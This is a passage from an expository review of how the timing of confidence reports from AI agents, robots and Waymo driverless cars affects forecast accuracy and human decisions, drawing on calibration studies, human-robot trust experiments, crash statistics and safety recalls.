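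The researchers also asked for forecasts on 1,140 short programming problems, without giving any feedback. Most models ranked the problems better than chance, and again all were overconfident. Newer Claude models ranked the problems better and were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. For the short problems and the contracts, the researchers had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

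### When does confidence become informative?

Studies of coding and household tasks leave open whether an agent with good final judgement could also spot a failing run early. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of the run, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal the researchers tried, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60, and at 90 percent of the run all were still below 0.70.

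The researchers trace this to the way the agents search. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It looked for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a famous pupil, and found the man only when it combined the clues. Its initial confidence of 70 percent referred to a line of search it soon gave up. On BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, 87 percent of runs had at least one such change of direction, and the average run had more than eight. Stated confidence had almost no relation to whether the final answer was right until the last change, after which the relation grew stronger with each step.

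The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 of the ordinary reviews in the coding study, perhaps again because the outcome is more visible. An agent that has found a person who matches all the clues in a question has good reason to be confident. Consistent with this, the final AUROC averaged 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on a set of expert-level questions that a web page is less likely to settle. The researchers found that, for such agents, starting again after a doubtful final answer worked better than intervening during the run.

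Training can improve an agent's early confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt the same text-based household tasks several times and state its confidence at each step. Training rewarded stated confidence with a better Brier score. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the AUROC of confidence stated in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Training that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence raised this AUROC by 0.02, which could be chance.

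Hathidara then examined what the model had learned, because a high AUROC can come from several sources. Confidence may be higher because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the run is nearly over. In a related experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, roughly matching or beating the trained model in two of three environments. To separate these sources, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and looked at the first steps, where the step number can't help much. The trained model's confidence predicted from the outset which tasks it would fail, but predicted much less well which attempt at a given task would succeed.

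Knowing which tasks an agent will fail helps with assigning work, but it isn't enough to decide whether to stop a run and start again. If every attempt would probably fail, starting again just spends more money.

### Chat models before and after an answer

Single questions allow a cleaner comparison of before and after, since a chat model can state its confidence, answer, and state its confidence again within moments. Kale (2026) did this with seven models on factual, logical and mathematical questions in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after answering than before. Most gains in AUROC, which measures this separation, were small, between 0.01 and 0.08. The largest was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, from 0.50 to 0.79, probably because working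 through a calculation reveals problems that aren't apparent from the question.

The one exception was the same model on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 even though calibration improved. The instructions also differed between the two stages. Before answering, the models had to think briefly about how the attempt might fail, but afterwards they only had to give a number. Part of any difference may therefore come from the wording, as it did with the coding agents that looked for bugs.

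*CALIBER* (2026) argues that a model's confidence before and after answering should differ, because only the later estimate is about a particular answer. If a model gets a question right in seven out of ten attempts, its confidence should be 70 percent beforehand, but once it has an answer, it may have good reason to raise that to 95 percent or lower it to 20 percent.

Having an answer can also make a model overconfident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for confidence separately, before asking for the answer, significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam-style questions.

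Cash and colleagues tested chatbots alongside people, and some of the chatbots judged their scores much less accurately after the task than before it. In the sketch-guessing game, ChatGPT expected to get 13.2 out of 20 and got 12.5, but afterwards it estimated 16.1. Gemini expected 10.0, got 0.9, and then estimated 14.4. On the trivia quiz, Gemini's estimates again got worse after the test, while ChatGPT's hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 improved, with Sonnet's typical error falling from 2.2 to 1.4 questions out of 22. All these chatbots date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of their errors are weak evidence about current models.

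## How does the timing of a report change what people do with it?

An accurate report is useful only if it leads someone to make a better decision. Researchers have studied how people respond to reports given before, during and after a task, but most experiments have tested only one of these timings.

### Reports before a task

The most detailed evidence on early reports comes from the 2022 study by Conlon and colleagues, in which 155 people each supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a grid of craters and debris. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, could let the robot drive itself, steer it with buttons or abort the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the ground it had already covered, so they couldn't see how dangerous the rest of the route was. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris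 knocked the robot into a neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself.

Before some of the tasks, participants saw a sentence above the map giving the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got *informed* reports, which the software based on simulations of the task, while others got randomly chosen labels. Some robots followed a good plan, and others made a random move half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of report or robot they had. Each participant did about eight tasks in total, including a set without reports.

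Participants started each task with 5 bonus points, which converted into pay. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If the robot had a probability *p* of reaching the goal alone, leaving it to drive was worth 5*p* points on average, while aborting was worth 2. With only those two options, a participant should have aborted whenever *p* was below 40 percent. Steering by hand for 30 moves, about the length of the grid, also left 2 points if the robot arrived safely.

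Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, but they also aborted more often. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the reports warned people which tasks were hard. Their statistical test covers successes, failures and aborts together, so a significant result doesn't prove that more robots reached the goal. Aborting instead of failing was still worth 2 points to the participant, and in a real mission it might save the robot.

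The effect was also smaller than Conlon and colleagues reported. They gave a Cramer's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.22 and called it moderate. But their test statistic of 19.813 from 904 tasks gives √(19.813/904), or 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treats tasks as independent, although each person did several. The quality of the driving mattered much more, with a V of 0.35.

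Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' questionnaire ratings of trust in the robot (*p* = 0.06 for its capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Trust was about one standard deviation higher for robots that drove well. The researchers suspect that people based their answers on the driving and ignored the quality of the reports. A good report should raise trust before easy tasks and lower it before hard ones, which could leave the average unchanged, so higher trust isn't necessarily the right goal.

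### Following reports that mean nothing

Conlon and colleagues also measured how people and robots shared the driving:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6)/(24 + 6), or 0.6. A value of 1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the person did.

People drove the robot themselves significantly more after a report of "bad" or "very bad" than after "fair", "good" or "very good". The researchers reported no significant differences within either group, so people may have treated the five labels much like two. Even after the worst reports, people let the robot do some of the driving.

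This analysis included the random reports, which people also tended to follow. The change in who drove therefore shows that people acted on the reports, but not that they could tell a good report from a worthless one. They had only about four tasks with reports to learn the difference. People would presumably rely just as much on a robot with an outdated map if it reported "very good" confidence.

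Some of the informed reports may also have been misleading. Conlon and colleagues describe the software as simulating the good plan for every robot, including those that then made random moves half the time. If that description is accurate, the reports overestimated the bad drivers. The reports did include "bad" and "very bad", so the error in the printed formula evidently didn't affect them.

*‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a follow-up paper at a robotics conference, reports better performance, more informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. But the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same 155-person study, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

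### When the first report goes stale

A report made before a task can quickly become wrong. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024), a wheeled robot with an arm estimated that it had a 96 percent chance of fetching a gearbox part. The researchers then cut the power to its motors and asked about driving to a screw, and it still estimated a 100 percent chance of success. After it failed to move on two commands, it lowered its estimate for fetching the gearbox part to zero.

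An operator who had heard only the first figure might have turned to other work. A good forecast is useful partly because it lets people stop watching the task, but they are then slower to notice when the forecast no longer holds. The 2022 grid study doesn't measure this delay, because its tasks were short and people got a report only at the start.

An early report could also influence people after a newer one has replaced it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one hears. It is a plausible risk here because people followed even random labels, but none of these experiments tested it. A direct test would give two groups different first reports, then the same update halfway through a run. If the group that first read "very good" was slower to take over, the early report would still be affecting its decisions.

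### Reports during a task

Updates can correct a stale forecast, but someone has to read them. Suppose the warehouse manager supervises ten robots, each on a 60-second delivery. If every robot reports every ten seconds, the manager gets a report every second. If the robots report only when their forecasts change, and that happens on one delivery in ten, the manager gets about one report a minute.

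In an experiment published in 2013, Desai, Yanco and colleagues tested a display of a robot's confidence. According to Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, operators had to follow a route, avoid obstacles and do secondary tasks while the robot's reliability changed. Their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people worked without the display and 16 with it.

As in the grid study, the display changed what people did without clearly changing how much they said they trusted the robot. People who had it divided the driving between themselves and the robot better, but it also increased their workload and made them switch between manual and automatic control more often. The comparison is weak, though, because the groups were small and differed in age (an average of 37 without the display and 22 with it), so age could explain some of the differences.

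Yanco concludes that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing. This would reduce the workload, but an operator who received no message couldn't tell whether all was well or the robot had missed a problem. Operators may also need reports of improved competence. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* argues that such a report can show a supervisor when to give control back. Its interface also had a button for requesting a new assessment, which lets people choose when to attend to one. The paper suggests that "fair" confidence could be a signal to watch more closely without taking over.

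The paper calls for full studies of how people use such reports. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a project page from the same group, describes one with 21 participants. They worked with a real robot that made a forecast before exploring an area and updated the forecast on the way. The study was meant to test whether this helped them manage the trade-off between attending to the robot and doing other work. The page gives no results, only a note that more information will follow.

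The group also took a robot to a simulated Mars base in the Utah desert, as *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) describes. A six-member crew spent two weeks there, according to *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024). Before each task, the robot reported whether it could reach an area, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out. After some early technical problems, it completed every survey the crew requested. The mission shows that such a robot can be useful in the field, but with only one crew and one robot, it can't show how much the reports contributed.

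### When the robot becomes unreliable

People also judge a robot by watching it, and the timing of its mistakes affects their judgment. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a robot unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched control, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more closely tied to people's own actions than to the robot's performance.

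The 2013 experiment measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or at the end. Yanco warns that a questionnaire given only at the end can hide such effects, because people tend to remember the beginning and the end best. These results concern early failures, which may affect people differently from early forecasts. An operator who sees a robot hit a wall has direct evidence of how it drives, while one who reads "bad confidence" has only the robot's own assessment.

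Robinette varied how well robots guided people in a navigation task and found a significant loss of trust after one failure. Later failures may matter less. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure.

### Explanations after a failure

An explanation after a failed run comes too late to change the decision to send the robot, but it can still affect what people do next. Thierauf and colleagues tested this online with 20 people, who watched videos of a robot with a jammed gripper. A person told the robot to pick up a parts container, and it responded in one of five ways. The table shows how willing viewers were to rely on the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

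| Response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fails and says nothing | 2.33 |
| Fails, then says that it can't pick up the container | 2.73 |
| Fails, then explains that its gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
| Warns before trying, then scoops up the container when told to | 4.01 |
| Warns before trying and scoops it up on its own initiative | 4.53 |

The last three responses scored significantly higher than the first two, but did not differ significantly from one another. In this study, giving a reason after the failure made a clearer difference than moving the message from after the attempt to before it. Timing may still matter, because with 20 people the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. The responses also differed in outcome, since both robots that gave a warning completed the task and the one that explained itself afterwards did not. Everyone saw the silent failure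 first, which may have affected its rating.

The robot's warning depended on an earlier failure. Its software keeps separate records for different conditions, such as normal operation and a jammed gripper, and uses the one that best fits its recent actions. In one demonstration, the robot estimated a 99 percent chance of grabbing the gearbox part. After it failed to grasp a screw, it switched to the jammed-gripper record and lowered that estimate to zero, although it hadn't tried to grab the part in the meantime. The warning came too late to help with the screw, but it gave the person a reason not to ask for the gearbox part.

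Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a physical robot arm, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards it said nothing, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the fault. When it named a fault other than freezing, it also corrected the mistake.

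In the puzzle study, people rated robots higher on trust and intelligence when the robots acknowledged a failure, even vaguely. The benefit was clearest for misplaced pieces and failed grasps, perhaps because these still needed fixing, whereas a freeze was over by the time the robot mentioned it. In the videos, admitting failure alone did not help significantly. The vague message in the puzzle study also asked the person to make any necessary repairs, so it gave people something to do. The fuller explanations came with a correction for two of the three faults, so the study can't separate the effect of explaining a fault from the effect of fixing it.

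Repeated failures of one type lowered the ratings less than failures of different types did. A familiar fault is easier to plan around. If the warehouse robot is late only when the floor is wet, the manager can give the wet routes to a person.

### Should an explanation restore trust?

Restoring trust in a robot is useful only if the robot deserves it. Suppose a jammed gripper makes every attempt fail. If the robot regains the manager's trust with a sincere-sounding apology, the manager will send it again and it will fail again. If it reports the jam instead, the manager can have someone clear the gripper first.

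In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot used expressive responses after making errors on construction-style tasks. People felt better about the interaction afterwards, but the responses only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability and capability. That may be sensible, since an expression doesn't repair the fault. The study recommends giving people something they can check, such as a photograph of the workspace, and having the robot ask for human confirmation after repeated errors.

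A promise to improve is riskier because it is also a forecast. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that made one and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing. A manager has to decide whether to rely on the promise before a later run can show whether it was kept.

### What the experiments can support

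The table below shows the timing of the reports in the four experiments that compared one kind of report with another or with none.

| Experiment | People | Timing of reports | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | 155 | Before | Informed, random or no report |
| Driving with a confidence display | 28 | During | Display or no display |
| Solving puzzles with a robot | 54 | After | Silence, a vague message or an explanation |
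| Watching a jammed gripper | 20 | Before and after | Five responses in videos |

Only the video experiment compares timings directly, and its participants had no decisions to make. Comparing effects between the other experiments wouldn't show which timing is best, because the tasks, robots and report contents all differed. A fairer experiment would give operators the same information before, during or after otherwise identical runs and record both their decisions and the results. It would also need to give them a second job, to measure how much reading the reports interferes with other work.

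Online experiments are good for testing whether a report can change behaviour at all. In the grid study, random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who got informed reports were simply more careful than those who got random ones. But the effect may be larger or smaller in a warehouse or a rescue mission. Participants lost a few bonus points for a failure, and taking control was unusually safe because debris didn't disturb the robot when a person was steering. A real operator working through a delayed video feed might crash where the robot would have got through.

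Single sessions also give people little time to learn how much to rely on a machine. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study of logistics professionals whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time even though it kept making mistakes. The professionals had learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. A warehouse manager who had seen hundreds of reports and their outcomes might also learn to ignore random labels, but an experiment with four such reports per person can't show whether they would.

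## What have the three timings shown about driverless cars?

Driverless cars have a much longer record than the robots in these experiments, and people's decisions about them have real consequences. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver and how often they have crashed. US regulators publish its recall filings, which describe what went wrong and how the company responded. Together, these sources show what people could learn before the cars entered service, what the cars detected on the road, and what people discovered only afterwards.

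### Why test miles can't settle the risk of death

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a driverless fleet must travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. It uses the 3/*n* bound for failure-free tests, counting miles instead of deliveries. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109, the human death rate per mile, gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

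Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

These figures still roughly hold. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the required distance without a death would be 214 million miles. California requires far fewer test miles. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that developers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without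 one before they apply to deploy. A fleet that drives 50,000 miles without a death could still have a death rate 5,500 times the human one. Testing over that distance can reveal a car that routinely drives badly, but judging its death rate requires other evidence.

### Simulations, reconstructions and safety cases

Simulation can supply many test miles at low cost. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test runs of Autoware Universe, a driving program, in realistic traffic. The program crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the program the exact position of every object and the colour of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore covers the program's planning but not errors in perception, such as missing a sign that closes a ramp.

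Engineers can also reconstruct real crashes. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This provides useful evidence about deaths without waiting for new ones. The results depend on the reconstructions being accurate and on the other driver behaving the same way. The sample also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have.

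A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Waymo's version groups possible hazards by type, sets a criterion for each and collects test results to show that the cars meet it. The company can redo this argument for each new version of the software before release, which it can't do with a mileage record. The argument depends on a complete list of hazards and on tests that resemble what the cars will encounter. For example, the software can meet every criterion and still drive through a gap between two traffic cones if nobody thought to test that situation.

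### What the car notices on the road

Waymo's cars are at "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Engineers call these limits on area and conditions the *operational design domain*. A car can easily check whether it has left its permitted area by comparing its position with a map. Temporary conditions are harder to check because the car has to detect them with its sensors.

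A car can recognise a hazard and still handle it badly. NHTSA (2026), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes a fault that could make Waymo's cars slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. Some cars also entered construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which could occur together: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second. Waymo's June 2026 update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

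When a driverless car's software is uncertain, it can request *remote assistance*, in which someone in an office gives the car information or advice while the car continues to do the driving. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause. On the facts so far, the car's own check worked, since it stopped and sent the right query, and the error came from the remote agent.

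### Why takeovers are a poor measure

When developers test a car with a driver behind the wheel, they can count how often the driver takes over. The count depends on the car's competence, but also on how cautious the driver is and where the car goes. Suppose two equally good cars each need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and once every 1,000 miles downtown. Over 10,000 miles, the car that does 90 percent of its driving on quiet roads will have about 1.9 takeovers, and the one that does 90 percent downtown will have about 9.1.

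As with the warehouse operator, a takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. Kalra and Paddock note that developers analyse each takeover afterwards to estimate whether it would have ended in a crash. That estimate is more informative than the count of takeovers, but it depends on the developer's simulator.

Measuring competence by counting requests for remote help also penalizes cars that are right to ask, as the Austin car was. A car that drives between the cones of a closed lane without asking for help scores better than one that stops to ask.

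### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows Waymo's comparison with human drivers, in crashes per million miles.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

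The categories overlap, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot between districts.

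For injuries, the benchmark also includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Without this allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

Chance can't explain the difference either. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we take the benchmark as exact and treat the crashes as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 percent. For serious injuries and deaths, the figures imply about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Under the same assumptions, that gives a wider interval of 85 to 99 percent.

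The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404, and they had 7 involving pedestrians against an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't sort them by fault, so the totals don't show how often its car was in front.

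### Checks and criticisms from outside

Waymo produced this comparison itself, although it used crash reports that it must file with the regulator and made the data public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024, and Waymo had the higher rate in one city, Austin.

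Both analyses found lower crash rates for Waymo, but they rank the cities differently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90 percent, and the smallest of the three in Los Angeles, at 65 percent. The studies cover different years and crashes of different severity, so both could be right, but they give passengers in San Francisco very different estimates of how much safer the car is.

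Another objection is that the average human driver is easy to beat, since the benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The second figure addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers.

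Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the gap, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent. Remote staff help the cars out of difficult situations, so the figures measure the cars and the staff together, not the software alone.

### Injuries first, deaths much later

Injuries are common enough to compare after relatively few miles. Kalra and Paddock use a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so the same formula requires 3.9 million injury-free miles. Real fleets do injure people, so they need more miles than that, but not hundreds of millions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison after 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The comparison now covers 38 times that distance,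 and the estimate has changed by two percentage points.

Over 271 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 national rate would be involved in about three deaths. A fleet half as deadly would be involved in one or two, and chance could easily produce the same count for both. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. The 95 percent reduction in that category is encouraging, but most of the 58 expected crashes would have caused serious injuries rather than deaths, so the reduction doesn't show that deaths fell by as much.

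### One record, many versions

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that studies of other safety technology also pool different versions, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse.

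Subtracting one update from the next gives a rough check. By March 2026 the cars had driven about 221 million miles and had 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). By June the difference had reached 841. If Waymo didn't change its method in between, the cars had between 80 and 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark from April to June alone, so their injury record doesn't seem to have got worse.

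However, if the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the pooled reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 78 percent. A bad new version could therefore do a lot of harm before the change was noticeable in the pooled figure.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it decided on a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. According to NHTSA's filing, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, while Sataua reports that rides resumed gradually from late July.

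The problem recurred in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate case, a car tried to get round police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. They had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

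Freeway construction was one of several specific weaknesses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers school buses, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the two recalls of November 2026.

| Situation | What the cars did | What exposed the problem |
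|---|---|---|
| School bus with its lights flashing | Slowed or stopped, then moved off too early | Reports of cars passing buses |
| Flooded road | Slowed, then drove into the water | An incident with an empty car |
| Closed freeway lanes | Entered and kept driving | Repeated incidents in two states |
| Police officer directing traffic | Failed to stay stopped | A collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view |

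In each case, people identified the fault by reviewing trips that had gone wrong. Those reviews came after the trips but during the deployment, so Waymo could still change the software or keep the cars away from the hazard. The assessments before release had missed the faults or judged them acceptable. During the trips, the cars often detected something, as when they slowed for water or stopped for a bus, but didn't act on it for long enough.

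### When a fix is a forecast

Releasing a repair involves a new a priori assessment, and two of Waymo's turned out too optimistic. After updating its software for school buses on 17 November 2025, the company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after the update. The update therefore didn't solve the problem, though it may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet had grown.

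A few weeks without an incident after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because failures come in clusters. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents in these two filings, 15 happened on three days. As with the warehouse robot's days on a wet floor, the useful number of trials is closer to the number of different closures than to the number of cars that passed them. The cars may not have met a difficult closure in those weeks.

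### How both findings can be true

Waymo's crash comparison does not cover the freeway driving at issue in the ban, because Waymo says its cars have driven too few freeway miles to analyse. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives at speed past road workers and hits nobody. Even if all eleven autumn incidents had injured someone and Waymo had counted them, the reduction in injury crashes would have dropped only from 82 to 81 percent.

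An average over hundreds of millions of miles is good evidence about ordinary city driving, and the recalls don't refute it. To judge competence at closed lanes, a regulator would need to know how many closures the cars had encountered and how many they had handled correctly. None of the published figures gives that share. Before California lifts the ban, Waymo must likewise show that its cars can safely detect and respond to specific road hazards, including construction zones and emergency vehicles.

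## How can the three assessments be combined into a reliable report?

Waymo's reviews of past trips led to repairs, and later trips tested the repairs. A warehouse can run the same cycle on purpose. Before each delivery, the robot's software makes a forecast. During the delivery, monitors check whether the forecast still applies. Afterwards, a review scores the forecast and corrects the next one.

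### A forecast that expires

Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to carry a parcel 30 metres down aisle 4, and 90 of its 100 rollouts finish in time. Its software could send the manager this report:

> This report for delivery 212 was issued at 14:00. The parcel has an 80 percent chance of getting to within half a metre of the goal in 60 seconds (90 percent before correction for past results). This estimate applies to a dry floor, afternoon traffic and a parcel under 5 kilograms. It assumes that the 13:58 map of the aisle is still right, that the robot knows its position to within 30 centimetres, and that its wheels reach full speed. The software version is 6.2. The report expires at 14:10, or earlier if an assumption fails.

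The first figure comes with its standard, so a reviewer will know what to measure. The conditions show which past runs the correction came from. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a summary of its call for proposals, similarly asks for machines that know the conditions under which they learned each ability. The assumptions are things the software relies on that could turn out false during the run.

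The manager can work out the expiry time from how often the aisle changes. If someone blocks or clears it at random times, about once every two hours, a map has a 92 percent chance of still being right after ten minutes and a 61 percent chance after an hour. A manager who wants that chance to stay above 90 percent should stop using the map after about 12 minutes, in this case at 14:10. A software update should also end the forecast at once.

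### Monitors and a second forecast

Each assumption needs a monitor, and each monitor needs a planned response.

| Assumption | Monitor | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The map is right | Camera compares the aisle with the map | New forecast |
| The wheels reach full speed | Wheel sensors | New forecast at the measured speed |
| The robot knows its position | Markers on the floor | Stop and call a person |
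| Nothing else important has changed | Progress compared with the rollouts | New forecast, and a person looks for the cause |

Neither the position check nor a new forecast can rely on the robot's own estimate, so the robot has to stop. The last row covers assumptions that nobody thought to list.

Suppose the camera detects a pallet. At second 30, the manager might read:

> At second 30 of delivery 212, the 80 percent forecast no longer applies because a pallet that is not on the map is 9 metres into the aisle. The robot has passed it and is at 12 metres. Its chance of arriving in time is now 55 percent. A worker can still finish the delivery on time if called before second 40. No other monitor has raised an alarm.

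The deadline for calling a worker matters as much as the new probability, since a warning at second 45 would be too late to act on. The report states only that no monitor has detected a problem with the other assumptions, not that they are true.

A full reassessment took 46 seconds in the event-triggered experiments, which is too long for a 60-second task. The engineers would have to simulate likely disruptions in advance, such as a pallet at each of several points a few metres apart, and store the results for the robot to look up.

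### A scored review

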